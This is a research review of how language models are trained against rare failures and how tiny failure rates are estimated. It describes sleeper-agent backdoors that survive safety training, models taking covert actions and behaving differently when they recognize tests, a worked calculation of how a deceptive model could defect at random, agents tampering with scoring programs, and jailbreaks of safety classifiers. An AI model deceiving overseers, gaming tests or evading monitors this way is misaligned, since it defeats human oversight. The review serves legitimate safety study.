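In a 2023 critique of Redwood, an anonymous group that included two technical AI safety researchers called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, mostly without success. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best-defended models still classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly after an attacker had made barely visible changes. Redwood had taken on a harder problem by letting attackers write anything they liked. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

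Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on its follow-up work, replied that critics can tell a similar story about any ambitious project after it fails. Several of his own most successful projects had gone ahead against the advice of people who expected them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the work poorly, and should have realized much sooner that its methods were unlikely to succeed.

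Steinhardt also thought that Redwood had combined two difficult goals when it needed only one. It wanted robustness against attackers who could use any input, and it chose a kind of failure that only people could judge. Redwood cared mainly about the first, so he would have started with the simplest task that allowed unrestricted attacks.

The critics answered that they had no objection to the choice of problem, but that many others had already tried to solve it and Redwood had brought no new idea. They conceded that reading too much beforehand can make researchers dismiss ideas they would have learned from testing.

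Another commenter, Dan H, thought the critics had compared the project with the wrong research. He saw it as closer to earlier projects at Meta and elsewhere, in which people wrote text to fool language models and researchers trained on the results. He guessed that perhaps 100 papers had used this approach before Redwood, but he still considered it underexplored and was glad Redwood had investigated it. A member of the project accepted the comparison. He added that he had fooled one of Meta's models, which judged whether text was positive or negative, by hand in about 10 minutes, but had needed the tools to fool Redwood's classifier.

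In a further reply, a commenter recalled Redwood's early plan not to count mistakes caused by misunderstanding the text. Excluding those might have made the goal feasible, even if defending against every possible mistake was not. The commenter acknowledged that the distinction had not stayed clear in practice, which is consistent with Ziegler's own complaint about the task.

Another reason the image results are an imperfect guide is that an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, while Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences with almost no downside. This leeway explains how the filter could do so well on ordinary text. It did not protect the filter from a determined attacker, as the critics said Redwood should have expected from the earlier research.

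Redwood tried the simpler tasks that Ziegler had described. According to Steinhardt, the team stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted, and it could have decided to stop after one or two. The decision took longer partly because the team was unfamiliar with earlier work, and it spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a version of a known problem with gradients.

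## Training language models against rare failures since 2022

Redwood's filter screened the output of a story generator that nobody depended on. Soon afterwards, millions of people were using chatbots, and developers had to stop those models from giving dangerous instructions or deceiving their users. Researchers have tried changing the training objective, attacking a model's internal states during training, adding separate classifiers, and training directly against deception. The failure rates reported in the main experiments are usually between a few in a thousand and several in a hundred. Most of the test prompts are hostile or invite misbehavior, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

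### Training on the worst responses

Developers usually fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that earn a high reward. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Let r be the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Standard RLHF maximizes the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

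G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

An average score lets excellent responses make up for a terrible one. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2024) replaces the average with CVaR. Its algorithm scores each batch of responses. It trains on whole batches at first and gradually narrows to only the worst responses, because a model that sees only failures early on has no successes to learn from.

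One of their tasks was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In one example, the review calls a film awful and breaks off at "The acting". The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50 for sentiment, and the risk-averse model's scored +0.69. The risk-averse model called the acting fantastic, which raised the score but contradicted the review.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let operators choose the tail fraction after training. Their full objective is

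maximize over π: E_α E_x [ CVaR_α(G(x, Y)) ]

where CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − E[(η − G)₊] / α }

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula applied to the lower tail, because G is a reward and low values are the bad ones. During training, each prompt gets a newly drawn α, which the model receives as an extra input. A small additional network predicts η, the point where the tail begins, for each prompt and α.

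The main experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it with tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at fractions in between. The table compares it with models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each for a single fraction. Higher scores are better. The safety score comes from a model that rates harmfulness, and the review score is the probability that a classifier calls the text positive.

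| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 90% is close to training on the average. On film reviews, it raised the overall score but lowered the score on the worst fifth below that of the untrained model, which tail objectives are supposed to prevent. The film-review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. On the safety task, by contrast, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures than the one trained on the worst 90%.

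These scores can't be converted into a failure rate. The smallest fraction used in training was 10%, far above one in a million. A model trained only on its worst 0.01% of responses would have to generate about 10,000 responses for each one it learned from.

The objective also gives little weight to rare dangerous prompts, because it takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a disaster, that prompt contributes only a thousandth of the objective, whatever α is. Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm gives such prompts more weight because it picks the worst cases from a whole batch. Liu and colleagues add that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α, and they advise developers of high-stakes systems to restrict users to a range the developers have validated.

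Other researchers put the tail into a constraint. Safe RLHF, an existing method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, then maximizes helpfulness while limiting the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the new model's cost with the starting model's at every quantile q:

∫ w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

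Q_ref and Q_π are the cost quantiles of the two models, κ is the required improvement, and w sets the weight on each quantile. In the CVaR version, w is zero below the 0.9 quantile, so only the 10% of responses with the highest cost count.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this version gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The same cost model that guided the training judged these responses. At a 3% failure rate, a million similar prompts would produce 30,000 unsafe responses. The average cost was slightly worse than Safe RLHF's, as expected when the constraint excludes nine responses in ten. On a separate set of harmful requests, with another company's model as judge, the advantage nearly disappeared. The CVaR model's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, and the rest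 were ties.

Researchers have also applied DRO to language-model training. Group-robust preference optimization (2024) gives more weight to whichever labeled group of people the model serves worst. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does not use groups. One version trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while an opponent may change the distribution of examples up to a total variation distance of ρ. At ρ = 5%, the opponent can move 5% of the total probability from the easiest examples to the hardest one. This makes the method sensitive to mislabeled examples, as is the method of Hashimoto and colleagues.

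In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) apply risk measures to a form of fine-tuning in which a model's responses compete with an opponent's for people's preference. Unlike an average win rate, CVaR can distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. They prove that a model can still train against copies of itself under such a measure, which avoids training a second model. They report better safety scores with no significant drop in the overall win rate.

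### Looking for responses too rare to sample

Even with a tail objective, a model learns only from the responses it happens to write. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that progress then stalls because reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when that response is sampled. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses and so gets fewer corrections.

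Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find what the first rarely produces. Its target gives each response a probability proportional to

p(y|x) × e^(−λ × r(x, y))

where p is the first model's current probability and λ controls how strongly the search favors low rewards. Suppose a terrible response has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −10, while all others have a reward of 0. With λ = 1, its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the target gives it a probability of about 2.2%. The second model learns to imitate this target, and training lowers the first model's probability of the bad responses it finds. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside.

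In a toy experiment, a small model added at most two tokens (words or pieces of words) to a single prompt, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. With ordinary reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then leveled off. With RePULSe, it kept falling and reached a much lower level, at almost the same average reward.

They then tried models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of hostile and ordinary prompts. RePULSe achieved a better balance between average performance and the rate of very bad responses, even though it made only half as many updates to the main model. Each evaluation of the larger model covered 10,000 responses. By the 3/n rule, even zero failures in that many responses would not rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000.

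RePULSe works best when more ordinary training would barely improve the model. When the model was still improving, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues also expect difficulty with a model that starts out well behaved, because the second model then has few bad responses to learn from. Yet a well-behaved model with a very rare flaw is the case that matters most for high-stakes reliability. RePULSe also searches only for bad responses to prompts it already has, not for unusual prompts that would make a bad response likely.

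### Attacking internal states

Some failures are triggered by prompts that no adversary could write during testing. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger discusses a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. Developers can't include the factors in a test, but someone may publish them after the model is in use. The trigger could also be a date, because text about the following year's events doesn't exist when developers test the model.

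Hubinger develops a suggestion of Christiano's, which is to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, could be "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely a real input is to fit description a and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if one does. The training penalty is roughly

max over a of P(input fits a) × P(unacceptable behavior, given that it fits a)

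The probability of a described situation multiplied by the model's failure rate in that situation can't exceed the model's overall failure rate, and equals it when the description covers every failure. If a situation comes up once in a million uses and the model misbehaves in half of those cases, the penalty is at least one in two million. Honest mistakes don't count as unacceptable, so a model could meet the standard by doing nothing when in doubt.

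Estimating the conditional probability is the hard part, because the overseer can't run the model on the input and has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger concluded that the approach is unlikely to work without much better tools for understanding those internals.

Latent adversarial training is a cruder relative of this idea that researchers can already use. A language model turns a prompt into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Write f for the part of the model that computes them and g for the part that turns them into a response. For a harmful request x, with a harmful answer ỹ and a refusal y, the attacker and the model solve opposite problems:

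attacker: minimize over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

model: minimize over θ the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The attacker looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes the harmful answer likely, and the model learns to refuse despite that change. This doesn't require knowing which prompt, if any, would produce those activations. Christiano had said such an attack would need a restriction on the adversary, and the limit ε on the size of δ is that restriction.

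In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked four layers at once, along with the numbers that represent the prompt's words. They tested Meta's Llama-3-8B with six forms of harmful request, from plain questions to automated attacks.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, range over six forms | General-knowledge test | Harmless requests answered |
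|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9–49% | 63.8% | 100% |
| After refusal training | 0–14% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With internal attacks added | 0–7% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

The true success rates may be lower, because the automated grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. However, the researchers still found ways to get forbidden answers manually. An attacker who succeeds 7% of the time needs about 14 attempts on average, which would deter a casual user more than a patient one.

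Another experiment suggests that the training partly hides bad behavior instead of removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost test performance in models trained without internal attacks and 60% in models trained with them.

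Newer work has concentrated on making adversarial training more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes an alternative to updating all of a model's parameters and reduces the resources needed for both the attack and the defense. The experiments cover language models used as classifiers, and it is still unclear whether the gains carry over to models that write free text.

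### Classifiers around a chatbot

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and block its dangerous responses, as Redwood did with its story generator. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the response as the chatbot generates it and can stop it partway.

The training data come from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Language models generate examples for each kind, and the developers add variations and a large pool of harmless text. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas Redwood had to pay people to label every snippet.

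False positives also have different consequences in the two systems. When Redwood's filter rejected a harmless sentence, the generator wrote another, but someone whose legitimate chemistry question is blocked gets no answer.

Anthropic first invited outside testers to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version had a refusal rate on ordinary traffic 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the chatbot without classifiers, and it required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

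Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Preventing universal jailbreaks is a much looser standard than Christiano's, because a system can meet it and still give an occasional dangerous answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one answer can do.

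*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) changes the design in three ways. First, the classifier evaluates a response together with the conversation that led to it, because a response can look harmless out of context. Second, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Third, some of the classifiers are probes, which take the chatbot's activations as input and need little extra compute because the chatbot has already computed them. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with running the more compute-intensive classifier on every exchange. Testing included more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

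Screening in stages saves money, but the first classifier can miss harmful exchanges that the second would have caught. Suppose a cheap classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and passes 5% of exchanges to an expensive one that costs 50 units. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per exchange. If the two classifiers miss 2% and 5% of harmful exchanges respectively, together they miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, compared with 5% for the expensive classifier alone. Developers can compensate by giving the cheap classifier a very low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm at that stage adds only some computation.

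### Models that misbehave on purpose

The hardest case for adversarial training is a model that behaves badly only under conditions its developers don't test. Hubinger and colleagues built such models for the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". One kind acted harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. This behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behavior.

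This can happen when an adversary finds prompts that resemble the trigger and make the model misbehave, and training then penalizes misbehavior on those prompts. The model can avoid the penalty by never misbehaving, or by misbehaving only when it sees the exact trigger. Both solutions have the same training loss, and the second may be the smaller change for a model that already misbehaves on the trigger.

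Attacks on internal states have worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully in response to a trigger phrase, and tried to remove the behavior without using the phrase. One model's responses to the trigger initially scored −12.9 for harmlessness. Ordinary training on people's preferences raised the score to −8.7, and adding internal attacks raised it to +2.7. Another model's score rose only from −4.6 to 0.0. These results don't support the team's suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. The team knew roughly what harmful behavior to train against, the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and an average score doesn't show how often the trigger still works.

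In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, studied covert actions in models with no planted trigger. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. To reduce them, the two organizations trained models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. At 0.4%, a million situations like the test cases would still produce about 4,000 covert actions.

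The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing tests. Suppose a model recognizes a share s of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts covertly at rate v otherwise. The measured rate is

(1 − s) × v

A result of 0.4% could mean that v is 0.4% and the model recognizes no tests, or that it recognizes 90% of tests and acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Training could lower the measured rate by reducing v or by raising s, but only reducing v makes the model safer in use. Anthropic's 2026 security incidents showed that models don't always behave better when they believe a situation is simulated.

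Making tests indistinguishable from real use would remove this confound, but a deceptive model could still misbehave at random. Hubinger considers a model that wants to defect at least once in deployment without being caught in training. If it cooperates with probability c at each step, its chance of getting through m training steps and then defecting somewhere in n steps of deployment is

cᵐ × (1 − cⁿ)

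The model's best choice is cⁿ = m/(m + n). With equal numbers of training and deployment steps, its chance of success is 25%. With 100 times as many training steps as deployment steps, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Developers of a popular chatbot are in the opposite situation, because the model will handle far more requests in use than they could check.

### Whether robustness keeps up with capability

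In 2023 FAR AI, a safety research organization, argued that AI systems may stay vulnerable even as they become far more capable. Its main example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs could defeat the adversary. FAR AI also pointed to the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to make image classifiers robust. If this pattern continues, it is risky to train one AI system to score well under another, such as a reward model, because a capable learner will find and exploit the other system's errors.

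Robustness can improve, but a more capable model can still be easier to misuse. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 46.4% for an older Llama 2 model of similar size. Yet before any extra training, the newer model complied more often with four of the six forms of harmful request. Meta trained the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. FAR AI's later experiments found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without safety training, though they learned more from each adversarial example.

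The 2026 evidence also suggests that most of the improvement comes from work aimed specifically at safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports strong protection with only a small increase in refusals, using separate classifiers, extra training data and many hours of attacks. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, the two newer models did much better than Claude Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, which is very far from high-stakes reliability.

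## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

By the 3/n rule, n random tests provide little information about failure rates far below 1/n. Researchers have two main ways to estimate these smaller rates. They can make failures common in the test and correct the estimate accordingly, or measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate. Both methods require an assumption about failures that nobody has seen.

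### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution Q in which failures are common, instead of the distribution P that the system meets in use. Let c(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise. After n draws from Q, the estimated failure rate is

p ≈ (1/n) × [w(x₁)c(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ)], where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If the test makes an input 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much. Redwood's weighted estimate for its filter corrected for uneven sampling in a similar way.

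Suppose one trip in 10,000 is foggy, and a self-driving car crashes on 1% of foggy trips and on no others. The true failure rate is one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips have only a 1% chance of including a crash. Engineers instead simulate 10,000 trips of which half are foggy. Fog is now 5,000 times as common as in use, so each foggy trip has a weight of 1/5,000. About 50 of these trips end in a crash, and the estimate is

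(50 × 1/5,000) / 10,000 = one in a million

With 50 crashes, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate.

Now suppose a fallen tree blocks the road on one trip in 50,000, and the car also crashes on half of those trips. This raises the true failure rate to 11 in a million. If the simulator contains no fallen trees, the estimate is still one in a million, with the same 14% standard error, and the engineers cannot tell from the results that it is 11 times too low.

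To prevent this error, Q must be able to produce every input that can occur in use and cause a failure, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The estimate is still unreliable if Q produces some of these inputs only rarely. Suppose the other half of the simulated trips are ordinary ones, each with a weight of about 2, and include fallen trees at the usual rate. The estimate is then correct on average, but about 95% of such tests include no tree crash and still give an estimate of roughly one in a million. A test with one tree crash gives about 200 in a million.

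The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single draw would be enough. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing where all the failures are.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a good Q by studying less reliable versions of the same system. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall on a randomly generated track, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing from a random starting pose. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the training would have had about a 6% chance of finding no failure.

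Two or three falls are too few to teach a neural network which starting poses are dangerous, so the researchers trained it on records from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent fell much more often. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. It didn't have to predict the overall failure rate correctly. If the finished agent falls from the same poses as the early one but 1,000 times less often, the network still picks out the right poses, and the importance weights correct the rate.

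To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with

Q(x) proportional to P(x) × √f(x)

where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from x. The square root appears because the same start can lead to different outcomes. The sampling error depends on the average of P(x)f(x)/Q(x) over ordinary inputs, and this choice makes that average as small as possible. A pose that is 100 times as dangerous therefore gets 10 times as much extra testing.

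| Episodes needed | Driving, random tests | Driving, guided tests | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median savings for finding a failure were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. The median savings for estimating the failure rate were only 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. One failure is enough to show that an agent is unsafe, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

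Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually beat random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid because that humanoid had learned to handle those poses and still fell only from others. In another experiment, they had to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoids. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The humanoid chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

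All this depends on strong agents failing in ways related to how weak agents fail. That is plausible for failures of balance, but less plausible for failures that require skill, because a weak agent may be unable to produce them.

### Estimating without finding a failure

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a failure rate can be estimated without any examples of failure. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, and Christiano advised the project.

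Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would output a particular token on inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words. The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

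Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of each input token according to how much it tended to increase the target's score. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target score. The random walk can find tokens that raise the score only in combination, such as when the score is high only if the last two tokens match.

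The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which never searches for an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often that gap should reach zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

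Suppose the target appears only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the two values occur together in one input in 100 million. QLD can estimate this probability from a sample that contains each value six or seven times and never both together. But the parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. If the two values occurred together in one input in a million, the estimate would be 100 times too low, and the sample would usually contain no input with both values to reveal the error.

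Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the bell-curve method, which barely improved on guessing the same number for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, while the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation for two reasons. First, importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example. They illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is designed to make finding an input for a given output infeasible, but anyone can still estimate the probability of a particular output by treating the hash as random. Second, developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. Activation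 extrapolation could reduce failures that no adversary has found, the gap Christiano worried about in 2018.

The task is still a long way from real failures. Developers who feared a single token could simply block it, whereas a harmful plan may unfold over thousands of tokens. The scoring also complicates the comparison. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

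An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they didn't need this adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, then copies the survivors and changes them slightly. Repeating this can split a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

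When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the others on two of the three models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A team deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer that bias. The staged method also draws its activations from a fitted distribution instead of real inputs. On hexadecimal strings, the distribution fit poorly in the tail and some estimates were far too low.

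*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how activation statistics change from layer to layer instead of drawing samples. Parulekar and Liu note that this can beat random sampling even for rare events, but only in untrained networks with random weights.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses once may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. Developers can measure this probability for every query, including those the model seems to handle safely.

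Let Q(n) now be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A deployment with 100,000 queries should include about one above Q(100,000). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ k × ln n + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Along this line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

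Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.0045%, so −ln Q is 10, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.034%, so −ln Q is 8. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.8. If that factor holds for each further tenfold increase, −ln Q at 100,000 queries is 8 × 0.8² = 5.12, which gives an elicitation probability of 0.6%. At a billion queries, the forecast is 12%. If the true factor were 0.9, these probabilities would be 0.15% and 1.4%, so a small error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended.

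The main experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than generating thousands of answers.

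The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

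The advantage was larger for predicting how often a query would exceed a fixed danger level. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the bell curve. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because small risks add up.

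A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the fixed sentence with real answers. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but queries can change later as users find new applications and attackers replace approaches that stop working. The experiments extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries requires six.

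### Cheaper estimates for a single query

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repetition takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead, with a deliberately unsafe version of the same model as Q. To make this version, they calculate the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add it to the model's activations as it writes. They mix this altered model with the original so that every answer the original could give remains possible. Language models assign an exact probability to each answer they write, so the weights are easy to calculate.

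The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals and a second language model to judge which answers are harmful.

The results also show that testing one answer per question can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each, 74% had produced at least one. Ordinary rewording could also change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. A test set containing only the first wording would badly understate the risk.

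Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a new set, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split 7,725 paraphrased queries into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampling method from statistical physics. The method starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and is more likely to keep the new version if it is closer to the rare behavior. The resulting distribution has the same exponential form as the one RePULSe uses to find bad responses.

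They tried this on a very small model that writes children's stories, looking for text that is extremely hard to read. For the same number of generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than with direct sampling. The estimates for the rarest text are probably correct only to within an order of magnitude. The search worked because readability is a matter of degree. For a yes-or-no failure that almost never happens, researchers would first need a graded measure of how close an answer comes to it, and a poor measure would lead the search away from some failures.

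### What current tests can resolve

Published safety tests mostly still count failures directly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave in its tests. One test measures the average share of runs, across 25 scenarios, in which an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

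Faisal also reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Since 62.8% is not a multiple of 0.8%, some scenarios must have had several variants. If a model never cheated in 125 runs, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 2.4% on its cheating rate. Even 1,250 runs without cheating would lower that bound only to 0.24%. The test can easily separate the best models from the worst, but it can't distinguish a model that cheats once in 10,000 runs from one that cheats once in a million.

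More runs of the same scenarios would not fully solve this. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs on average across 25 scenarios could be cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. If 1% of real tasks could lead it to cheat, a random set of 25 tasks would have a 78% chance of containing none of them.

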